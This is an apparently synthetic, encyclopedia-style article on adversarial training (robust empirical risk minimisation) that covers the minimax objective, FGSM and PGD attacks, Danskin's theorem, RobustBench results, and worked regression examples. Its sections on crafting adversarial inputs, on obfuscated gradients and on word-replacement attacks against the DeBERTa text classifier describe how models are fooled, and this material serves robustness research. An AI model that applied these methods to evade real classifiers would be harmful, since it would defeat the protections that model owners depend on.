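# Robust empirical risk minimisation: minimax training and its reading as implicit smoothing

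## The robust training objective and the ideas behind it

Robust empirical risk minimisation trains a predictive model so that small changes to its inputs do little harm to its predictions. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a set of examples. The robust version finds the highest loss within a small neighbourhood of each training input and minimises the average of these worst losses. Most machine learning researchers call the method adversarial training, after the imagined opponent who picks the bad inputs. The longer name comes from learning theory, where it appears in titles such as *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022).

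The correct answer for a training input stays the same during the search, so a model that does well must give nearly the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. Many authors describe the method as a kind of smoothing because it makes the learned function vary less as its input changes.

### Average loss

A training example consists of an input x, called the covariates, and a response y, which is the value or label to predict. The covariates are usually a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A model with adjustable parameters θ turns x into a prediction, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the prediction is from y.

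The quantity that matters in use is the population risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution D from which examples come. Nobody knows D, so in practice one averages over the n examples at hand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters that make this average smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose a model predicts θx from a single covariate x, the loss is squared error, and the training examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 6). With θ = 2, the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the losses are 0, 1 and 0, and the average loss is 0.33. ERM gives θ = 15/7, or about 2.14, which lowers the average loss to its minimum of 0.24.

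### Adversarial examples

A network with a low average loss can still have a serious weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network misclassify them. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

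The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 were enough to make a small network misread every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The result contradicted the common assumption that a classifier which does well on new images will also correctly classify images very close to a familiar one. Theorists are still working on the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a picture of a panda and a second picture that looks identical to the eye but that the network no longer labels as a panda.

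Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An opponent who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the output by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per pixel, the output moves by 0.78, although each pixel contributes only 0.001 on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

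### The robust objective

Robust ERM puts the opponent inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

In the formula, the vector δ is a change to the input x_i, with one entry per covariate. The bars denote its size, which is at most the radius ε, so x_i + δ ranges over a neighbourhood of the training input. The maximum is the largest loss that any such change can produce. The response y_i stays fixed because the opponent may change only the input. The sum and the factor 1/n average these worst losses over the training set, and minimising the average over θ selects the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) named the two parts the inner maximisation, which attacks a given model, and the outer minimisation, which trains a robust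 one.

In the three-point example, let ε = 0.1. At θ = 2, the worst input near the example (2, 5) is 1.9, where the prediction drops to 3.8 and the loss rises from 1 to 1.44. The line fits the example (1, 2) perfectly, but its worst-case loss there is 0.04. The slope that minimises the average worst-case loss is about 2.10, slightly flatter than the 2.14 from ordinary ERM.

Mądry and colleagues actually wrote the objective in its population form, with an expectation over D in place of the average:

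$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the set of changes the designer allows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) called the expectation the expected adversarial loss, and called its finite-sample version, the problem that training has to solve, the "(adversarial) empirical risk minimization problem". If the expected adversarial loss is near zero, almost no example from D has a harmful change available. A successful training run only shows that the loss is near zero around the n training inputs, and a model can achieve this and still fail near a new input, much as an ordinary model can fit its training data and predict badly.

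### Measuring the neighbourhood

The shape of the neighbourhood depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of δ. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so bounding it limits how far each covariate can move but not how many can move.

The ℓ2 neighbourhood of radius 0.5 around the point (3, 2) is a disc, and the ℓ∞ neighbourhood is a square with opposite corners at (2.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 2.5). The point (3.4, 2.4) lies inside the square because each coordinate has moved by only 0.4, but it lies outside the disc because its straight-line distance from the centre is about 0.57. The difference between the neighbourhoods is small in two dimensions, but it is much larger for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels. A corner of the ℓ∞ neighbourhood of radius ε is then at a straight-line distance of 28ε from the centre, so an adversary with the same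 ε can move the image much farther under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified ℓ∞ by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture images that look alike, and acknowledged that ℓ∞ does so only roughly. Other researchers have allowed rotations or smooth deformations, and Tsipras and colleagues think the right choice depends on the application.

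How far can an opponent push a linear function from within a given neighbourhood? The answer is the dual norm, which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, define for a vector of weights u as

$$\|u\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \langle u, v\rangle,$$

the largest change in output that an input change of size one can cause. Take the function 3x₁ − 4x₂. If ℓ2 measures the change, the best direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the output moves by 5, the ordinary length of the weight vector. If ℓ∞ measures it, the opponent can use (1, −1) and move the output by 7, the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm. With radius ε, the largest push is ε times the dual norm, and the quantity εmn above is a case of it.

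When a function is nonlinear, the ratio of change in output to change in input depends on which two points are compared. The function's Lipschitz constant over a region is the smallest upper bound on the size of this ratio there. For x² between 0 and 3, the ratio for points a and b is a + b, which approaches 6 as both points approach 3, so the constant is 6. A low constant means that a small change in input can change the output only slightly, anywhere in the region. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) defines uniform smoothness as an upper limit on this constant.

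Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to favour simpler or flatter functions. Weight decay, which Szegedy and colleagues used in their MNIST experiments, adds a multiple of the squared weights. In the three-point example, adding 0.1θ² to the average loss lowers the chosen slope from 2.14 to 2.10, which matches the robust ERM result with ε = 0.1 to two decimals. The match is a coincidence of these numbers, and it leaves open whether a worst case can always be rewritten as a penalty. The field's terms for these ideas overlap. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020), for instance, uses "smoothing", "denoising" and "regularization" for the same training step, in which the learner seeks a low empirical risk under a fixed smoothness constraint.

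### From Wald to neural networks

Abraham Wald introduced planning for the worst case into statistical theory. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* traces the definitions of loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules to a 1939 paper, but notes disagreement about how much the minimax principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called a decision rule a minimax solution if no other rule has a lower maximum risk. He thought such a rule reasonable when the statistician has no prior probabilities, and he described the problem as a two-player game.

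Mądry and colleagues trace their objective back to Wald, from whom they take the min-max form and the idea of an opponent. Wald maximises over the probability distributions that might have produced the data, while they maximise over changes to individual inputs.

The neighbourhoods in the robust training objective come from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that deals with problems whose data are uncertain. It describes the uncertainty as a set of possible values, without assigning them probabilities, and requires a solution to satisfy its constraints for every value in the set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, credit the field's rapid growth to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s, together with faster algorithms. In one example, they chose portfolios from ten assets using 300 past returns, then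 altered every return at random by up to 2%. At each return level they tested, at least one of the robust methods then beat the portfolio that had been optimal for the unaltered returns. They describe results of this kind as typical, although they report a single random trial.

The link to regularisation was also known before robust training was applied to neural networks. In least-squares regression, guarding against the worst bounded error in the covariate matrix is equivalent to adding a penalty on the length of the coefficient vector.

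Goodfellow and colleagues made worst-case training of neural networks practical by reducing the computation it needs. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each input and shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the shifted inputs. On MNIST this lowered the test error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, the error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, giving errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, which is good evidence that choosing a direction that raises the loss matters. They noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising a worst-case error, but presented it mainly as an effective regulariser.

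Two papers of November 2015 started from the min-max problem itself. Huang and colleagues dropped the ordinary loss from the mixture and minimised only the sum of the worst losses. They distinguished their approach from earlier ones that had stressed regularisation, because they wanted robustness for its own sake. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the same kind of objective from robust optimisation, with a neighbourhood of each training input as its uncertainty set. They did expect a regularising effect, because many test inputs lie close to training inputs of the same class. Since the exact inner maximum is intractable for most networks, they alternated between one step in the input to increase the loss and one step in the parameters to reduce it.

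A model that withstands a single-step attack may still fail against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a result in which Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attack that can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could keep that accuracy against the strongest attack allowed. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes many steps and returns to the allowed neighbourhood after each one.

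By then authors were already describing the method in different terms, and four readings have developed. The first is that it provides a guarantee, since a small robust loss means that no allowed change to the input can do much harm. The second is that it smooths implicitly, holding the function nearly constant around each training input, much as an added penalty on steepness would. The third is that it gives a biased fit that needs correcting, because it pulls predictions away from the truth wherever the true response varies within a neighbourhood. The fourth is that it changes the features the model uses. The model stops relying on patterns in the input that predict the response but that a small change can reverse, which may reduce its accuracy.

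## Training against the worst case: the algorithm and its guarantee

Mądry and colleagues first chose the guarantee they wanted, then looked for a training method that could provide it. Earlier defences had targeted particular attacks, so each remained vulnerable to new ones. The robust objective covers every attack within the allowed set, however the attacker finds it.

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p is above 1/2 and no other class can have a higher probability. A worst loss below 0.69 therefore means that the classifier is right everywhere in the neighbourhood. Because losses are never negative, if the worst losses average 0.07 over the data distribution, at most about 10% of examples can have a worst loss of 0.69 or more, and the classifier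 is right throughout the neighbourhoods of the rest.

This argument does not depend on how steep the function is. The probability p can vary between 0.8 and 0.999 within a neighbourhood without harm, because the prediction is correct at both values. On this reading, training aims for correct predictions throughout the neighbourhood, and any smoothness is a by-product.

### One training step

A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in a set changes. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculus gives the gradient with respect to the input. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls gradients a double-edged sword because anyone who can compute how to improve an image classifier can also compute how to alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong. Robust training uses the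 input gradient for the inner maximisation and the parameter gradient for the outer minimisation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues adopted, repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here x^t is the altered input after t steps and α is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every covariate moves by the same amount. The projection Π returns the result to the neighbourhood of the original input if the step has left it.

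Their settings for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are a radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale and seven search steps of size 2. A pixel value of 120 may then move anywhere between 112 and 128. The search starts at a random point in the neighbourhood, where this value might be 125. If the loss rises as the value increases, the next step takes it to 127. Another step would take it to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128. All the other values in the image move at the same time, so the sign of the gradient may change during the search, and the value would then decrease.

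After the last step, the algorithm treats the altered image as an ordinary training example with its original label and updates the parameters to lower the loss there. When training returns to the same photograph, the search starts from a new random point, so one search per visit is enough. A seven-step search adds seven gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs.

The projection depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ it clips each covariate separately, and for ℓ2 it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that most other measures of distance have no simple formula for the projection, and that existing PGD methods do not apply to them.

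Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the special case with one step of size ε from the unaltered input:

$$x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The step ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ neighbourhood, so it needs no projection. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, that corner would be the worst point. Mądry and colleagues found the linear approximation reasonable for small radii but not for large ones. At a radius of 8, their wider CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples, scored 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0.0% on PGD examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also reports this collapse with newer attacks.

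### The evidence from 2017

The inner maximisation looks intractable in theory because a deep network's loss has many local maxima. A search that only climbs may stop at one that is lower than a peak elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for an image clustered tightly, without outliers, and were much lower for robustly trained networks than for ordinary ones. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the neighbourhood. Between two of them the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The neighbourhoods seem to contain many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss, so it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

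They conjectured that no first-order (gradient-based) attack would find much worse inputs than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system need only be secure against opponents with feasible computing power.

The experiment supports the conjecture but cannot rule out rare, much higher peaks, as they acknowledged. If only one starting point in a million leads to such a peak, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 runs will all miss it.

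Even a perfect search would not make the robust loss small, because the network must also be able to represent a robust classifier. A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points when only a more complicated boundary can separate the squares around them. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had layers of two and then four filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn the digits by ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD. The robust training loss fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised standard accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy against a 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%.

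Their main MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. Its accuracy against PGD fell from 93.2% with 40 steps from one start to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts. An ordinary network with 99.2% accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 6.4% under FGSM, a much weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, the wider network scored 87.3% on unmodified images and 45.8% against the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary training, the same network scored 95.2% and 3.5%.

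Attackers without access to the network did worse. When they computed their changes on an independently trained copy, accuracy stayed at or above 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply once an attack's radius went a little beyond the 0.3 used in training.

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold, so a pixel more than ε below the threshold can change by ε without affecting the output. Here PGD training did produce flat regions, without being designed to. But when the researchers built these features into networks by hand and left out the robust training, PGD attacks made the networks misclassify every test image.

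### Where the benchmarks stand now

The 2017 accuracies are now of historical interest. Researchers mostly compare robust image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 models on it in July 2026 and found that the most recent dated from 2024. These are the most robust models on each of its four tracks, with radii on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

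| Images | Norm and radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Mądry and colleagues also used a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the best robust accuracy at that radius has risen by about 30 points since 2017, even though the test is now harder. The basic training loop explains little of the rise. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with plain ten-step PGD reached 46.95% under AutoAttack. The leading entries use much larger networks, and about a quarter of the models on the main CIFAR-10 track had extra training data. All four leaders also use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini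 and colleagues that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after robust training.

AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD alone. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack. Its training used a form of one-step method, so the result does not directly test the 2017 conjecture, but the nine-point gap shows that a good score against PGD is not enough to establish robustness.

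Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's searches far beyond their default length on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a subset of ImageNet. The searches often found their worst inputs after the point where AutoAttack would have stopped. Any attack can miss inputs that fool the network, so the accuracies in the table are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

### Differentiating a maximum

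The outer minimisation has a difficulty that ordinary training does not. It needs the slope of the worst loss,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and the worst input may move when θ changes. PGD training ignores the movement. It finds a bad input, holds it fixed, and differentiates the loss there.

Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of changes, and a loss whose gradient in θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. If a single change δ* then gives the highest loss, the shortcut is exact:

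$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

In the earlier three-point example, with θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the worst input near the example (2, 5) is 1.9. The loss there is (1.9θ − 5)², and its slope in θ is −4.56. If θ rises to 2.01, the worst loss should fall by about 0.046, and direct calculation gives a fall of 0.045.

The example (1, 2) is different. The line passes exactly through it at θ = 2, and the inputs 0.9 and 1.1 both give the highest loss, 0.04. A larger θ raises the loss at 1.1 and a smaller θ raises it at 0.9, so the worst loss has a kink at θ = 2 and rises on both sides. Danskin's theorem covers ties as well, but it then gives only the slope in a chosen direction h:

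$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

Because the maximum is taken over all the tied changes, a step lowers the worst loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst loss. They showed that the worst loss rises along this gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for a smooth function but can fail at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample and shows that the step can increase the robust loss at any learning rate.

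Suppose a model has two parameters, and inputs A and B tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. A step against A's gradient moves the parameters in the direction (−1, −2). The loss at A falls at rate 5, but the loss at B rises at rate 3, so the worst loss rises at rate 3. If the search had stopped at B instead, a step against B's gradient would have raised the loss at A at the same rate. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses at rate 1.

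Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for such averages, which Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The method runs PGD from several starting points to collect bad inputs, computes the parameter gradient at each, finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length, and steps in the opposite direction. The shortest average is (1, 0) for A and B, and zero for the inputs 0.9 and 1.1. Zero is correct there because no change to θ can lower the worst loss near that example.

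Exact ties may be rare in a deep network, but near ties can cause the same trouble. If the loss at B starts 0.03 below the loss at A, a step against A's gradient raises the worst loss whenever the step size exceeds 0.01. There is good reason to expect near ties, because *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different changes with similar losses. The restarts of 2017 had the same pattern. Peaks of similar height make the inner search easier, but they make it risky to rely on a single peak in the outer step.

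The practical damage seems limited. A version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the gradient at any maximiser is a valid subgradient. A step against a subgradient can bring the parameters closer to the minimum even if it raises the loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so the evidence there is experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, the new method made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster in the early stages, provided they had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common rescaling of a network's internal values. With batch normalisation and the usual kinked activation functions, plain PGD training still did better,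 and the paper has no theory to explain why.

Adversarial training may also never converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a game in which the attacker and the model take turns playing their best response. It can happen even with a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust. *AT-Field* (2026) traces a similar failure to the training examples, since updates for different batches can push the parameters round in a cycle.

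### What an inexact search leaves unproved

The guarantee concerns the true maximum, but PGD returns only the highest loss it has found. If the highest loss it finds near some image is 0.2, the true maximum is at least 0.2 but could be 3. A low average of these losses could therefore mean either that the network is robust or that PGD missed its weaknesses.

The inexact search also weakens the justification for the outer step. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is approximate, although training still seems to work in practice. Mądry and colleagues had already argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of changes, so the theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that set. This explains why training makes progress against the inputs that PGD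 finds, but it also limits the guarantee to the smaller set. Liang and colleagues add that a poor inner solution can point the outer step in a misleading direction, and that people usually stop the inner search early to save time.

Training may even make the search worse. The outer step lowers the loss the search returns, either by removing the bad inputs or by changing the network so that gradients no longer lead to them. Security researchers call the latter obfuscated gradients. The FGSM-trained network had learned to defeat its training attack but was still easy to fool, scoring 95.1% on FGSM examples and 0% on PGD examples.

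Another gap is that the search maximises cross-entropy, while an attacker wants a wrong prediction. With three classes, of which the first is correct, one change to the image might give probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The loss is then 1.08, and the prediction is still right. Another change might give 0.45, 0.55 and 0, which lowers the loss to 0.80 but makes the prediction wrong. Of these two changes, the search would select the first, although only the second causes an error.

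Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the min-max formulation because a search for high cross-entropy can be a poor way to find the errors that exist. The original guarantee still holds, because a cross-entropy below 0.69 throughout the neighbourhood rules out every error. As Cevher explains, their attacker instead takes each wrong class in turn and looks for the change that raises its score furthest above the score of the correct class, then keeps the most successful change. The model still minimises cross-entropy on the result. The attacker and the model therefore optimise different quantities, so one's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

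To prove robustness, some methods compute an upper bound on the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score across the whole neighbourhood. If the bound is negative, no allowed change can alter the prediction. Liang and colleagues describe continuing efforts to make such bounds tight without making them too slow to compute. The exact maximum can be computed only for small problems and certain kinds of network. For most networks trained with PGD, then, the guarantee has strong experimental support but has not been proved.

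### Why the outer problem is harder

Gradient methods work best when the gradient changes gradually as the parameters move. This is smoothness of the loss in the parameters, and it is distinct from flatness of the learned function in its inputs. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, start from an earlier bound by Liu and colleagues on how much the gradient of the robust loss can differ between two settings of the parameters:

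$$\|g(\theta) - g(\theta')\| \le K\,\|\theta-\theta'\| + 2\varepsilon M$$

Here g(θ) is the gradient of the average worst loss at θ. The constant K bounds how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the parameters, and M bounds how fast it changes with the input. Ordinary training has only the first term, so nearly identical parameters have nearly identical gradients. The extra term does not shrink as θ′ approaches θ, because the worst inputs for two almost identical models could lie on opposite sides of the neighbourhood.

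The bound allows for such jumps but does not prove that they occur. Kanai and colleagues therefore analysed a linear classifier, for which a formula gives the worst input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the worst change moves each covariate by the full ε, in a direction that depends on the sign of its weight. If a weight changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the worst value of that covariate jumps by 2ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the worst change moves continuously on a sphere as the weights change, and the robust loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero. For general models, they found that the robust loss is locally smooth when the worst input lies inside the neighbourhood and, under the ℓ2 norm, also when it lies on the boundary.

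Their analysis implies that when training makes the loss flatter in the inputs, the gradient of the robust loss tends to change faster as the parameters change. This is because the worst input can move farther for a given change in the parameters, just as a slight tilt of the ground moves the highest point of a gently rounded hill much farther than that of a sharp peak. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why robust training is harder than ordinary training. They applied EntropySGD, an optimiser that averages over nearby parameter settings, and found that it sped up training and improved robust accuracy.

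### Present uses

Robust training is still used mainly on image classifiers, where Bunzel describes it as the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences. Its min-max structure has spread to related problems, and Cevher lists two examples. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, in which the opponent alters the parameters instead of the inputs. The other is a fairness objective that minimises the highest robust loss of any class.

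Language models need a different neighbourhood because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Several methods run PGD on these numbers, holding the label fixed as before, and update the model on the altered embeddings. This avoids a slow search through possible rewordings at every training step. It also changes what the guarantee covers, since most points near an embedding do not correspond to any word, and a synonym's embedding may lie outside the neighbourhood. Some researchers attribute the approach's limited success to this mismatch. Two later methods keep the altered embedding within the region spanned by the embeddings of a word's synonyms.

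Raina and colleagues measured the benefit on models that classify text. In one test, DeBERTa, a BERT-type language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary training, it scored 88.96% on unmodified reviews and 20.42% against an attack that replaces words. With PGD training on embeddings, it scored 88.24% on unmodified reviews and 26.70% against the attack, a modest gain in accuracy under attack. Adding altered reviews to the training data gave a similar 26.11% against the same attack. This method scored 37.43% against the character-level attack that had produced the altered reviews, compared with 26.05% for PGD.

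The method of Latorre and colleagues appeared to do far better, scoring 61.07% against the word-replacing attack. Raina and colleagues traced the gain to a side effect of rescaling every parameter gradient to the same length, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions. Its probabilities barely changed when the attack tried a new word, so the attack had little information for choosing replacements. Ordinary training with the same rescaling reached 53.03%. When the researchers recalibrated the models' confidence before attacking them, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

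## One response for every input in the neighbourhood

Robust ERM changes the input of a training example but keeps its response. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, and one training example is a house of 100 square metres that sold for £300,000. With a radius of 5 square metres, training compares the predictions for 95 and 105 square metres with the same £300,000, even though larger houses usually cost more. The loss near this example is zero only if the model predicts £300,000 for every area from 95 to 105.

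### The worst squared loss

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, writes the robust objective for regression with squared loss. The inner maximum is then the largest value of (f(x′) − y_i)² in the neighbourhood, and it has a simple form. The squared error is largest where the prediction is farthest from y_i, which must be at the top or the bottom of the range of predictions. Let N_i be the neighbourhood of x_i, and let sup f and inf f be the highest and lowest values that f takes or approaches there. Then

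$$\max_{x' \in N_i} (f(x')-y_i)^2 = \Big(\max\big\{\sup_{N_i} f - y_i,\;\; y_i - \inf_{N_i} f\big\}\Big)^2$$

If the predictions in the neighbourhood range from 2 to 5 and the response is 3, the lowest prediction is 1 away from the response and the highest is 2 away, so the worst squared loss is 4. The worst loss is zero only if f equals y_i throughout the neighbourhood.

The same quantity can be written with the midpoint m of the range of predictions and half its width, r:

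$$\max_{x' \in N_i} (f(x')-y_i)^2 = \big(|m-y_i| + r\big)^2$$

In the example, m is 3.5 and r is 1.5, and (0.5 + 1.5)² is again 4. A function whose predictions vary by 2r within a neighbourhood therefore has a worst loss of at least r² there, whatever the response is. This is why the method can be called a smoother. It also causes problems in regression, because the true response usually varies within a neighbourhood.

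A similar result holds for classification with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The maximum loss over a neighbourhood is 0 only if the classifier predicts the same class, y_i, everywhere in it, though the probability it assigns to y_i may vary.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, split the robust error into two parts. An opponent succeeds on an example if the classifier is wrong there, or if it is right but gives another class somewhere within the radius. In the second case, the input lies within the radius of the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume, which is the probability that an input lies that close to the boundary. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong and 12% lie near its boundary, including 2% that it gets wrong. The bound is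 17%, but the exact robust error is 15%, because the bound counts the 2% twice.

### Ordinary loss plus an increment

The training input belongs to its own neighbourhood, so the worst loss is never below the ordinary loss. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus an increment that cannot be negative:

$$\max_{x' \in N_i} L(f(x'),y_i) = L(f(x_i),y_i) + \Big[\max_{x' \in N_i} L(f(x'),y_i) - L(f(x_i),y_i)\Big]$$

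In the smoothing interpretation of robust ERM, the term in square brackets is a penalty on variation. It is zero for a function that is constant across the neighbourhood.

The increment is an unusual penalty, though, because it depends on the response. Let e be the error at the training input, f(x_i) − y_i, and suppose that the prediction can rise or fall by up to D within the neighbourhood. For squared loss the increment is then

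$$D^2 + 2D|e|$$

With D = 0.5, the increment is 0.25 where the function fits the example exactly and 2.25 where it misses by 2, so the same variation adds nine times as much to the loss at the badly fitted example. Weight decay adds the same amount to the loss whatever the responses are. With 0-1 loss the dependence is reversed, since an example the classifier already gets wrong has an increment of zero, however close the boundary is.

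One can remove the response from the increment by bounding it. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) factorises the increment for squared loss and assumes that predictions and responses all lie between −B and B. The increment is then at most a constant times the largest change in the prediction:

$$\max_{x' \in N_i} |f(x')-f(x_i)|$$

The paper gives the constant as 3B because of an error in one of the factors. The correct value is 4B. The paper then proposes training on an ordinary regression loss plus a multiple of this largest change.

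The paper compares the two objectives on a wheat dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. Minimising the worst squared loss gave an error of 1.30 on unmodified inputs and 1.78 under attack. Ordinary squared loss plus the smoothness term gave 1.22 and 1.62. The differences between the two objectives are not much larger than the reported spreads of about 0.1. Replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, gave 0.97 and 1.01. On these data, the choice of loss mattered more than separating out the smoothness term.

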